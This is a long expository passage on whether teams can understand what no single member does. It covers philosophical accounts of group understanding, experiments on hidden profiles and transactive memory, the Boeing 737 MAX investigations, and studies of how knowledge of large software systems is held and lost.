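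Boyd replies that no one at Dependable is in that position. Nobody there understands how to fix a whole car, so if the garage produces this understanding, the garage itself must have it. But this assumes that a single understanding of the whole car exists. There may instead be several people who each understand a part, along with a sensible order for inspecting cars. The person who worked out that order may understand the interactions between parts better than anyone who now follows it.

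Boyd also points out that the garage can solve problems that no mechanic could solve alone, and that customers sensibly treat the garage, not a particular mechanic, as the expert. This argument is more persuasive because it is based on what the garage can do. How strong it is depends on whether the mechanics can handle faults that the usual inspection was not designed to find.

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, defines understanding entirely in terms of ability. On this view, someone understands a subject if she has enough of the appropriate abilities, and there is no need to look for a mental state behind them. Delarivière uses an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to decide whether the abilities belong to a group or to its members. An observer should ask whether treating the group as a single agent, with its own beliefs and aims, helps to predict and explain what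 it does.

Delarivière imagines three groups taking the same carefully designed exam:

- In the Composite Class, people chosen at random, including some experts, each add their own answers. The result is too disjointed for anyone to predict by treating the class as one person.
- In the Summative Class, the members write down what all or most of them agree on. Their answers are coherent, but "the class thinks" is only a short way of saying "most of the members think".
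- On the Expert Planet, every inhabitant does the job of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet as a whole answers as the expert would, although the inhabitants need not know anything about the subject.

Delarivière sees no good reason to deny that the Expert Planet understands the subject. The planet is unusual because there is no straightforward way to trace its answers back to what its inhabitants believe. In an ordinary garage there often is, because the mechanics pass questions about brakes to the brake specialist. A group's answer can be easy to trace even when none of its members believes it. If one person thinks that 3 + 2 is 4, another thinks it is 6, and they report the average, their answer of 5 clearly comes from their two beliefs.

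The planet is possible only in principle, and Delarivière does not say whether any real group is enough like it. Delarivière also allows that two groups may work equally well although one is an agent and the other is not. The difference is whether an observer gains anything by describing the group as a whole. Knowing which kind of group a team is therefore would not show whether it can repair a program.

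The philosopher Federica Malfatti holds in *Understanding phenomena* (2022) that to understand something, a person must be able to follow, and reasonably endorse, a theory, model or other device that adequately accounts for it. Endorsing a theory means taking it to be a good guide to reality, not merely adopting it for convenience.

Malfatti first considers a panel of experts who disagree about COVID-19 and settle on a theory that was everyone's second choice. The theory turns out to be right, but Malfatti doubts that the panel understands the disease, since the experts were lucky and may have adopted the theory only because they had to recommend something.

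Malfatti's preferred example is a group of science teachers who all privately deny that people are changing the climate. They prepare to answer pupils' questions at a school event, and agree that as a group they should follow the scientific community. They study the accepted theory and can explain, for example, why cycling to school makes a difference. Malfatti argues that none of the teachers understands climate change, because none endorses the theory, but that the group does endorse it and therefore understands climate change.

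In a note, however, Malfatti concedes that every teacher individually understands the theory. The group can't answer any question that a single teacher couldn't. Malfatti replies that a group's understanding may differ from its members' in only one respect, such as endorsement, and still be collective. That may be a good defence of the literal claim, but it gives no reason to expect more from the group than from a teacher working alone. Malfatti also suggests changing the example so that the group, like Boyd's garage, can do things none of its members can, but that brings back the problem of how the group grasps the theory.

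### Loose talk about communities

People could also go on saying that groups understand things without meaning it literally. Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* (2025), recommend this for scientific communities. They treat a sentence such as "the neuroscientific community understands hunger's effects on aggression" as loose talk, which is useful even if it is not strictly true. In their view, it is appropriate to say this when at least one member of the community meets two conditions:

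- She understands the effects partly because of social factors associated with the community.
- She or others have communicated this understanding in accordance with the community's norms, typically in a peer-reviewed article.

They call the view fictionalism because it does not require the community to be a real subject that understands. They call it revolutionary because it is a proposal about how people should use such sentences, not a description of how they already use them.

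The first condition gives the community an important role. Khalifa and Goldberg describe a review article that explains the effects of hunger on aggression in one paragraph, drawing on twelve publications by 67 authors. In one of these, three researchers compared possible hormonal explanations of why hungry male zebra finches become more aggressive. They took ideas from research on other animals and used commercial measuring kits. They also relied on earlier work to choose which veins to draw blood from, because blood from the jugular vein reflects hormone levels in the brain, while blood from a wing vein reflects levels in the rest of the body.

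Khalifa and Goldberg argue that these researchers could not have understood as much without the community, but are still the ones who understand. Someone who reads a thermometer at home knows how warm the room is partly because a company made the thermometer, but it doesn't follow that he and the company know it collectively.

Fictionalism also differs from the summative account. Under fictionalism, a community can count as understanding something even if most of its members don't, as long as one member does and has shared her understanding. If every neuroscientist privately understood something and none had published it, the community would count as understanding it under the summative account but not under fictionalism.

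Khalifa and Goldberg apply this to Copernicus, who published his theory that the planets go round the sun in 1543. His case meets both conditions, because he had learned from earlier astronomers and he communicated his theory in a book. They therefore think it acceptable to say that the astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543, although most astronomers rejected the theory. They suggest that if this sounds wrong, it is because such a sentence usually implies that the understanding is available to other members. A speaker can cancel the implication by adding that few astronomers were then in a position to appreciate the theory.

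The example makes the proposal less attractive. A ruler who asked astronomers in 1543 how the planets move would most likely have heard that they go round the Earth. If someone had first told him that the community understood planetary orbits, he would have expected a better answer. The added remark would keep the sentence from misleading him, but "Copernicus understood planetary orbits" is simpler and more informative.

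Khalifa and Goldberg write about whole disciplines and fields. They take no position on laboratories, co-authors or groups outside science, so a team of developers is outside the paper's scope, though they think their arguments may extend to such groups. They claim only that fictionalism does at least as well as theories that treat communities as subjects. If a manager applied their proposal to his team anyway, he could say that the team understands its program only if he could find at least one person who understood it and had passed that understanding on in the usual way.

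### When no individual understands

The hard case for fictionalism is a result that no individual understands at all. The first condition then fails, so Khalifa and Goldberg would not say that the community understands it. But they can make such cases rare, because they allow that a scientist can understand something while taking much of it on trust, and that understanding comes in degrees. A physicist who can explain how theory, detectors and statistics together revealed the Higgs particle understands the discovery to some extent, even if she couldn't check most of the work. The same is true of the mathematicians who wrote the overview of the classification.

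This deals with many of Nielsen's examples, but it may give a group too little credit. Suppose three specialists each understand a different third of a machine well and the rest poorly. Together they can answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Fictionalism lets us say only that the group understands the machine as well as its best-informed member does, but the three can achieve more than that by consulting one another. Khalifa and Goldberg could reply that helpful colleagues are part of each specialist's environment, just as her instruments and journals are. That would describe everything the group can do without saying that it understands the machine.

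The philosopher Alexander Bird devised a case, about knowledge rather than understanding, in which nobody has put the parts together. Dr X, a physicist, sets out to show that *p* is true, while Dr Y, a mathematician, sets out to prove that if *p* is true, so is *q*. An assistant will publish a paper announcing *q* as soon as both results arrive. Apart from sending in their results, the researchers have no contact with each other or the assistant, so when the paper comes out, neither knows that the team has proved *q*.

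In *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, Kallestrup (2022) argues that the team nevertheless knows *q*, because its members could easily retrieve and endorse it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that such a team is only in a position to know *q*. In another of Bird's cases, a scientific paper sits in a library after everyone who knew its contents has died or forgotten them. Bird thinks science still knows the result, but Kallestrup and Lackey think it does not.

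Hiller and Randall (2023) count more things as group knowledge. In *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, they argue that a computer printout can itself be a group's knowledge, even if no member has read it, as long as the group is organised to gather such information and the arrangement is working properly. But they don't credit a group with everything it will eventually work out. For example, mathematicians who need three years to prove a theorem don't know the proof in the first week.

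Khalifa and Goldberg take the opposite view of unread results. They imagine a laboratory thermometer that posts its readings on a website. If no one on the team ever looks at the website or the thermometer, they say, the team does not know the temperature. Likewise, programs that search data for causes only put people in a position to understand what the programs find. By the same reasoning, a computer-checked proof would give mathematicians no understanding until one of them had studied it.

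Bird's research team is a poor model for understanding a complicated system, whether or not it is a good one for knowledge. Anyone who sees that *p* is true, and that *p* implies *q*, can conclude at once that *q* is true, so it seems harmless to credit the team with that conclusion before anyone has drawn it. Developers looking for the cause of a fault may need weeks for this last step, which makes them more like the mathematicians in their first week than like Drs X and Y.

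### What to expect of a team

Some of these disagreements are only about words. Suppose Boyd and a fictionalist spent a year observing Dependable Autobody and agreed about what each mechanic knew, whom he talked to, and which faults the garage could diagnose. Boyd would say that the garage understands cars, while the fictionalist would say that the mechanics do, with one another's help. But they would have no reason to predict different results for the next car.

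Other disagreements are about how the parts of an explanation are combined, which should affect what a customer expects. For example, three garages could have equally good records on familiar faults. In the first, every mechanic understands the whole car. In the second, specialists report to a chief mechanic, the only person who understands how the parts interact. In the third, each specialist looks at the car in turn, and nobody considers it as a whole.

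| | A new fault involving two parts | The most knowledgeable person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Every mechanic understands the whole car** | Any of them may trace it | The others can carry on |
| **Only the chief understands it** | The chief may trace it | Nobody left can trace such faults |
| **Nobody considers the whole car** | They may fix it if each part looks faulty by itself, but cannot say why it happened | One station needs a new specialist |

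The summative account distinguishes the first garage from the second, so a customer who uses it can tell what would happen if the chief left. Fictionalism, if extended to garages, would count both as understanding cars, because one person's understanding is enough. Someone who thinks the third garage understands cars because its repairs usually work will expect too much of it when a car has a new kind of fault.

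The mechanics in the third garage might still learn to trace such faults by talking to one another, without any of them ever knowing the whole explanation. None of the philosophers' examples documents a team that does this. The navigators on the Palau come closest, but they found a new way to share a calculation they already knew how to do. A researcher could look for a better example by giving a team a series of faults that none of its members had seen before, then asking each member separately to explain what had happened. If the team kept diagnosing the faults correctly but no member could explain them, even when given time to think and asked good questions, it would be hard to maintain that only individuals understand.

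## What a team needs besides having all the pieces

The three engineers in the billing office together know every fact that explains the double charge, but they don't predict it. Their company needs to know how they can combine those facts to make a correct prediction, whether or not a team can understand something that none of its members understands. Logicians have defined what a group could know by pooling its facts, and psychologists have measured how often groups manage to pool them.

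### What the engineers could work out together

Logicians say a group has *distributed knowledge* of something if a person who knew everything each member knows would know it. This standard definition comes from *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. If one member knows that *p* is true and another knows that *p* implies *q*, as Bird's Dr X and Dr Y do, the group has distributed knowledge of *q*.

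To work out a team's distributed knowledge, logicians list the possible states of the world and cross out those that at least one member can rule out. Take three yes-or-no questions about the night the clocks go back. Does the job run twice? Does each run get a new identifier? Does the payment service check only identifiers? There are eight combinations of answers, and subscribers pay twice only if all three answers are yes. Suppose they are, and each of three engineers knows one answer. Each engineer is left with four combinations and can't tell whether the fault will occur. Two engineers who share their answers are left with two. All three answers together leave only the right combination, so the team has distributed knowledge of the double charge even before anyone has thought of it.

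This knowledge is only potential. Baltag and Smets (2025) describe it as implicit in the group, and Ågotnes (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, distinguishes it from what is true after the members have shared their information. Sharing can make a true statement false. Before the engineers talk, it is true that subscribers are going to pay twice and the payments engineer doesn't know it. The team has distributed knowledge of that whole statement, but it becomes false once they talk, because the payments engineer finds out.

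The definition also leaves out most of what makes pooling knowledge hard. It doesn't require anyone to ask the question, and it assumes a perfect reasoner. By this standard, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them, however long the proof. Nor does the definition account for false beliefs. The billing engineer believes the job runs once a night, so when she hears that it sometimes runs twice, she may decide her colleague is mistaken.

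### When one clever colleague is not enough

Crescenzi (2026) proves in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* that if people reason imperfectly, a team can't always realise its distributed knowledge by having everyone report to one wise colleague who draws the conclusion.

Crescenzi begins with two people, Bob and Carol, and two possible states of the world. Bob recognises the first state when it occurs. When the second occurs, he thinks it could be either, because he fails to reason that he would have recognised the first. He is like someone who would hear a fire alarm but concludes nothing from its silence. Carol reasons perfectly but can't observe which state has occurred. The usual calculation implies that the pair can't identify the second state, since neither of them can rule out the first. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she can infer the second state from his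 uncertainty and tell him.

In this example Carol can do all the reasoning. For larger groups, Crescenzi proves that there are two possibilities. Sometimes one member can make every inference that anyone else can, and the others need only report to her. Otherwise two members each draw conclusions that the other may miss. Everyone has to report to both of them, and the two then have to tell each other what they have concluded.

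At the end of that second conversation, one of the two knows everything the group could know, so Crescenzi's result isn't the missing example of a team that understands something no member does. It does suggest that a manager who collects a statement from each engineer and gives them all to one clever person may miss a conclusion that further discussion would produce. The proof assumes that everyone is honest and can talk for as long as they like. It also covers only one kind of imperfection, failing to recognise what you know or don't know. Real colleagues also forget things and may not realise which facts matter.

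### Groups that choose the wrong candidate

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups pool their facts when the right answer depends on it. Students met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. According to ratings from other students, candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each, and all three had four bad points. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read a selection that made A look worse. One version divided the facts about A and the main rival, B, as follows.

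| | A's good points | A's bad points | B's good points | B's bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member read** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **The four members had between them** | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best choice only by combining the facts they don't share. Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 percent chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, only 18 percent did, although the researchers had warned everyone that the others might have different facts. In the version shown in the table, support for A fell from 25 percent of members before the discussion to 20 percent afterwards. All seven groups that chose A had started with at least two members who preferred it, so there is little sign that groups discovered A's merits through discussion.

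Part of the explanation is probability. If each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all four know has a 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 76 percent, chance of coming up, while a fact that only one of them knows has a 30 percent chance. Stasser and Titus also proposed that people mention facts that favour the candidate they already prefer.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Groups also decided better when they brought out more of the facts that only one member knew, with a correlation of 0.56 reported in *‘I’ve Just Been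 Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). The correlation with how much they focused their discussion on such facts was only 0.25. Mentioning a fact seems to matter more than continuing to discuss it.

Professionals show the same preference for facts they share. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three physicians diagnosed two hypothetical patients and mentioned shared facts earlier and more often than unshared ones. In Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons's *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, senior executives looked up their own information about job candidates, so the researchers had not planned who would know what. The executives still talked most about the information they had in common. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups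 and found that teams that shared more information performed better. But teams shared less when their members differed more in what they knew, which is when they most needed to share.

Understanding a fault differs from choosing a candidate because the three facts about the billing program form a chain, whereas A's good points just add up. That could make the engineers' task easier, because anyone can check the chain once somebody has stated it, and Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups share more information when they can show that an answer is correct. It could also make the task harder, because a fact about identifiers sounds irrelevant to someone who thinks the job runs once a night. The experiments are good evidence that facts stay hidden, but weaker evidence about whether engineers would see the connection once they had shared all the facts.

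### All the facts in one head

Even a person who has all the facts may not use them well. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) removed the group discussion and gave individuals the information directly. Each person had to choose a professor from three candidates, using three lists of facts that each made the wrong candidate look best.

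| How people received the facts | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One person read one list, chose, read the other two and chose again | 4 of 16 |
| One person read all three lists before choosing | 14 of 18 |
| Three people read one list each, then discussed the choice | 1 of 15 groups |

The people in the first two rows ended up with identical information and differed only in whether they had already formed an opinion. Faulmüller and colleagues think that people who have a favourite look harder for weaknesses in facts that count against it. The numbers are small, and the difference between the first row and the last could be due to chance. But the experiment suggests that a complete exchange of facts would not have helped many of the groups.

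An engineer who arrives at a meeting with a diagnosis is in the same position as the people in the first row. One remedy is to delay diagnoses until the team has shared its facts. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which groups that exchanged facts before preferences solved the problem 40 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for groups that exchanged preferences first.

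Teams of AI agents, language models that exchange messages as they work on a task, have shown the same weakness. Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado built HiddenBench, which *Consilience* (2026) describes as a set of 65 problems in which every agent receives the shared facts and a private clue. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) reports that the teams did worse than a single agent with all the information. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams did at least as well as their average member but worse than their best, even when their instructions named the expert and told them to defer. Fear of embarrassment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the agents have no careers to protect. But models that learn from human writing may pick up human habits of discussion.

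### Knowing who knows what

People in established teams usually learn whom to ask rather than telling one another everything. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this *transactive memory*, in which each member remembers some things and, for the rest, remembers who knows them.

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995), Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested whether training together helps a team perform. They taught students to assemble a radio from a kit with dozens of parts, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, all the students built a radio from memory in groups of three, and those who had trained together kept the same partners. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. Videotapes showed that their members tended to remember different parts of the task, trusted one another's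 knowledge and got in one another's way less. In the statistical analysis, these signs of transactive memory accounted for most of the benefit of training together.

In a later experiment, students who trained in one group and then worked in another lost the advantage of training together, which suggests that the advantage didn't come simply from getting used to working in a group. Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) trained people separately and gave some of them written information about what each partner was good at. The groups given this information did about as well as those that had trained together, which is strong evidence that the advantage came from knowing who knew what rather than from getting to like one another.

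Unlike software teams, the groups in the original experiment never had to combine knowledge that only one member had, because everyone had learned to build the whole radio. For *Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams* (2000), Samer Faraj and Lee Sproull surveyed 69 software teams and measured how well each one coordinated its expertise, which meant knowing where expertise was, recognising when the work needed it, and applying it. Teams that did this better earned higher ratings from people outside the team, even after Faraj and Sproull controlled for how much expertise the team had and for formal methods such as plans and meetings.

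Faraj and Sproull surveyed each team only once, so they could not show that coordination caused success. People in a successful team may also describe their teamwork more favorably. But the survey results agree with the experiments. Nicholson and colleagues list a 1995 study of hidden profiles in which making it clear who knew what improved both the exchange of information and the decision.

Team members can also be wrong about who knows what. The scheduler engineer never asks about duplicates, because he is sure a colleague has dealt with them.

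### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, a vane that measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air gave false readings, which activated MCAS, a flight-control function that moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

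The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. It needed signals from both the vane and an acceleration sensor, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during development, Boeing extended it to low speeds. Engineers removed the requirement for the acceleration signal, which would not have been present in slow flight, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. One faulty vane could now activate MCAS repeatedly.

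Two investigations traced who knew about this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019) brought together experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), nine foreign regulators and NASA. The Democratic majority's staff on the House transportation committee wrote the committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from interviews and internal documents.

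| People | What they knew or did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who redesigned MCAS | Knew that it now worked at low speed and moved the stabiliser further | Assumed that pilots would correct a false activation within seconds |
| Staff involved in a 2012 simulator test | Knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic | Boeing did not tell the FAA |
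| An engineer in 2015 | Asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane | The question led to no change in the design |
| Chief project engineer | Approved the redesign | Told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one vane |
| Chief technical pilot | Asked the FAA in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Wrote months later that he had only just learned it worked at low speed |
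| Airline pilots | Knew a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself | Did not know that MCAS existed |

Knowledge was divided within the FAA too. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing acknowledged that its employees had told some FAA staff about the redesign but had misled the group that set pilot training requirements. Prosecutors charged Boeing's chief technical pilot with fraud. His lawyers argued that the company's engineers had not told him about the change, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

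The most important connection people missed was in the cockpit, where the false readings that activated MCAS also set off a stall warning, which shook the pilot's control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabiliser, but without these other alarms. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a "complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted, and had not updated some of them when the design changed. An expert on any one part could therefore find the analysis of that part reasonable and still not foresee what the crew would face.

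An engineer could have described MCAS to a pilot in a few sentences, so this was not a failure of explanation. Much of it was a failure of communication, and not all of that was accidental. According to the House committee, notes from a 2013 meeting at Boeing record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more scrutiny from regulators and more training. Boeing had also promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

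But I don't know and nobody else does whether better communication alone would have been enough.

Some of the facts were available inside Boeing, but there is little sign that anyone put them together and worked out what a crew would experience if one vane failed just after take-off. In that respect it was also a failure to understand, caused partly by poor communication.

Before the second crash, Boeing and the FAA already understood the basic mechanism, but they misjudged how long they could safely wait for a fix. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without one there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

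### Four conditions for collective understanding

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, define collective understanding by what a group can do, without assuming that it has a collective mind. A group has it when its members understand different things, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine disagreements, and can keep these abilities as people leave or the evidence changes. No member has to understand everything or agree with the others. A repository of documents doesn't count unless people can use it. Zhu and colleagues propose this for engineers and have not tested it on real teams.

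The experiments and the MAX case suggest four conditions that would help a team to meet this definition. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | What it means in the billing office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known interfaces | A current record states what each part assumes about the others | Plausible, with support from the MAX case |
| A map of who knows what | The scheduler engineer knows who can tell him how the payment service recognises duplicates | Good: experiments, and a survey of software teams |
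| Someone responsible for interactions | One engineer has to follow each change through all three parts | Plausible, with support from the MAX case |
| A habit of asking | Engineers check their assumptions with colleagues before they offer a diagnosis | Partial: exchanging facts first helps, but asking by itself may not |

A record of interfaces has to cover rare interactions as well as everyday ones, because near-decomposability makes the rare ones easy to overlook. The MAX documents show how such a record can go out of date. No experiment described here compares teams with and without good records.

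The case for making someone responsible for interactions is similar. Crescenzi's proof gives it some theoretical support, since somebody has to receive the facts and draw the conclusion, but the proof also shows that one person may not be enough. Nor does the right title guarantee that a person has the facts. Boeing's chief project engineer approved a design without knowing a crucial fact about it.

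Asking questions brings out facts, but people still have to use them. Nicholson and colleagues describe a study in which each group member had to argue for a different candidate. Members mentioned more of the facts that only they knew, but the groups' decisions were no better. At Boeing, an engineer asked the right question about the vane three years before the first crash. A team needs someone who must answer such questions and can change the design if the answer is bad.

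These conditions are stricter than Boyd's mutual reliance, but they still depend on people being willing to share what they know. If a company stands to lose money when a fact comes out, better information about who knows what may not help.

Zhu and colleagues suggest testing a team before it takes over a system. Its members should have to find the relevant experts, combine what they know, apply it to a problem and say which questions remain open. For example, a manager could ask the billing team what will happen if the company moves the program to a country where the clocks go back from midnight to 11:00 p.m. The repeated hour there ends before the job starts at 1:30, so the job runs only once and nobody is charged twice. A team that has learned only to fear the clock change will probably get this wrong. Besides giving the right answer, the team should be able to say who supplied each fact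 and warn that restarting the job after a crash could still charge everyone twice.

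## Who understands a large program, and how that understanding is lost

Most experiments on how groups pool their knowledge have used students and invented problems. Researchers found a similar pattern among professional programmers on real projects. A few people hold most of a program's design in their heads, and their colleagues learn it by asking them.

### Designers who "saved" the system

Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 large projects for *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988). One of the main problems they found was the "thin spread of application domain knowledge". Many people on a project could program, but few knew much about the business or military operation the software had to support.

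In *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, Johnson quotes a passage reporting that on about a third of the projects, one senior engineer had remarkable control over the direction and outcome. Colleagues sometimes described this person as the one who "saved" the system. These designers stood out because they knew the application far better than the other developers did.

A third of 17 projects is only five or six, and people looking back on a success may give one person too much credit. Interviews can show whom colleagues relied on, but not how much of the system that person understood.

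### Team historians at Microsoft

In *Maintaining Mental Models* (2006), LaToza, Venolia and DeLine studied developers at Microsoft through two surveys and 11 interviews. They invited 1,000 people to each survey. In the first, 104 software engineers responded and said which difficulties were serious problems for them. The second had 176 respondents. The interviewees could talk in detail from memory about their product's architecture, its history and who owned which part, but they had written down very little of this.

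| Difficulty | Called it a serious problem |
|---|---|
| Working out why code was written the way it was (its rationale) | 66% |
| Making sense of other people's code | 56% |
| Finding out how code had changed over time | 51% |
| Getting enough time with senior developers who know the code | 34% |
| Making sense of their own older code | 17% |

Developers looked for the rationale in the code first, and if they couldn't find it there, they asked a teammate in person. They rarely recorded the answer, so the next person had to ask again. Some thought they didn't know enough to add a comment, or worried that a comment under their name would make them the expert. Almost every team had a "team historian", often the lead developer, who answered such questions.

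Fewer than one in five of the people invited to take the survey replied, and LaToza and colleagues asked developers what they found difficult but did not test what they understood. Interviewees said that teams almost never kept design documents up to date, while survey respondents said their teams kept about half of them current. LaToza and colleagues could not explain the difference.

In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson looked more closely at what a team loses when someone leaves. They interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers, and later surveyed 56 people. "Black-box" comprehension of a component means knowing what it does, and "white-box" comprehension means also knowing how. Levy and Feitelson add "unboxable" comprehension, which covers the assumptions and considerations behind the component. Nobody can reconstruct these from the code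 alone, so the team loses them when the developer leaves if they are poorly documented.

One of Levy and Feitelson's interviewees described parts of a program that nobody knew well any more. People could still fix bugs there, but no one understood the module's "philosophy". A manager recalled people who could easily debug systems they knew very little about. A team can therefore be able to repair a module without understanding it well enough to redesign it. Levy and Feitelson deliberately kept ideas that only one person had expressed, so their interviews don't show how common such modules are.

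### How many people can a project lose?

Programmers call the number of people who would have to leave before a project stalls its truck factor, from the joke about how many of them a truck would have to hit. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). They began by scoring how far each developer was the author of each file:

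score = 3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*)

Here *FA* is 1 if she created the file and 0 if she didn't, *DL* is the number of changes she made to it, and *AC* is the number other people made. Creating a file adds about as much to her score as making seven later changes. A developer with a high enough score counted as an author of the file. The researchers then removed the developer who had authored the most files, then the next, and so on until more than half of the files had no author left. The truck factor was the number of developers removed.

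The estimated truck factor was one or two for 65 percent of the projects. The researchers asked developers from 67 of the projects about their results. In 84 percent of the answers, developers agreed at least partly that the researchers had identified the main authors, but they agreed at least partly with the estimated truck factor in only 53 percent.

The second figure is lower partly because writing a file is different from understanding it. A colleague who reviews every change to a file may understand it without ever having edited it, while the file's author may have forgotten it. The cutoff of half the files is also arbitrary.

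Avelino and other colleagues later examined what happened when such developers actually left, in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019). Of the 1,932 popular GitHub projects they followed, 315 had lost all of their key developers. New people took over 128 of these, or 41 percent, and kept them going. The researchers could see who had changed the code, but not whether the other 187 projects found no successors because nobody could understand the programs, because nobody wanted them, or for some other reason.

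### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had already offered an explanation of why a program suffers when its programmers leave. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main thing programmers produce is their own knowledge of the program, and that code and documents are secondary. Naur called this knowledge a "theory", in the sense used by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The theory need not be abstract or scientific, and a person may form one while deciding where to put furniture.

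In the first of the two cases Naur relied on, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular computer. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. B had the annotated code, full documentation and the right to ask A for advice. In several major instances, B proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Members of A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years on, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible but that all the additions had made it useless.

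The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and training, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

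According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things she could not do from the documents alone. In the billing office, they might look like this.

| Ability | For the billing program |
|---|---|
| Explain how each part of the program relates to the world | The job runs at 1:30 because the sales figures for the previous day are complete by then |
| Justify why each part is as it is | The payment service compares identifiers, not customers and dates, because some customers buy two subscriptions on the same day |
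| Respond well to a request for a change | A customer who pauses a subscription is like one who gets a free month, so the program already has most of what it needs |

Unlike the veteran operator whose knowledge is tacit, Naur's programmer can answer almost any question about the program. However, she can't write down all the answers in advance.

His argument for this depends on the third ability. To make a change well, a programmer has to see which existing feature the new request resembles. A pause also resembles a cancellation followed by a new subscription, and a programmer who treated it that way might delete the customer's payment history. Naur thought no list of criteria could settle such questions, any more than a list could tell someone how to recognise a face. More rules wouldn't help either, because people would need further rules for applying those, and so on without end.

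This is a good argument that documents cannot replace judgment. It doesn't show that people can't acquire judgment by reading documents and then working on the program, as students learn mechanics from a textbook and its exercises. Naur compared programming to playing an instrument, which people learn best with a teacher, but some musicians teach themselves. Much of what teams forget is also easy to write down. For example, a one-sentence comment in the code could have recorded why the payment service doesn't compare dates.

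The compiler case is better evidence for Naur's view than the argument about rules, since group B missed things that the documents did contain. But B could take its proposals to A, so it had less reason to study the compiler closely than a group working alone would have had. Naur chose both cases and doesn't report any in which newcomers managed well.

### The death of a program

Naur described programs as living, dying and sometimes reviving. A program lives while a team that has its theory remains in charge of it. It dies when that team breaks up, though it may keep running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. In the version of the billing story where the payments engineer has left, the payment service could be dead in Naur's sense and still bill subscribers correctly for years.

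To revive a program, new programmers have to rebuild its theory, which Naur called "strictly impossible" to do from the documentation alone. He thought few programs would need reviving, because the new team would usually include someone who knew at least part of the old theory. If no one did, he advised companies to throw the code away and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more and possibly less.

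Even a living program can decline, because programmers can usually make a given change in several ways that work, but only some of them fit the theory of the program. The others are patches that conflict with the theory, and only someone who has it can tell the difference. Weizenbaum had described the same decline in programs patched by many people, and Naur's account suggests why careful tests don't prevent it. A test checks what the program does, so a patch that works will pass even if it conflicts with the theory.

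### Engineers who work without the theory

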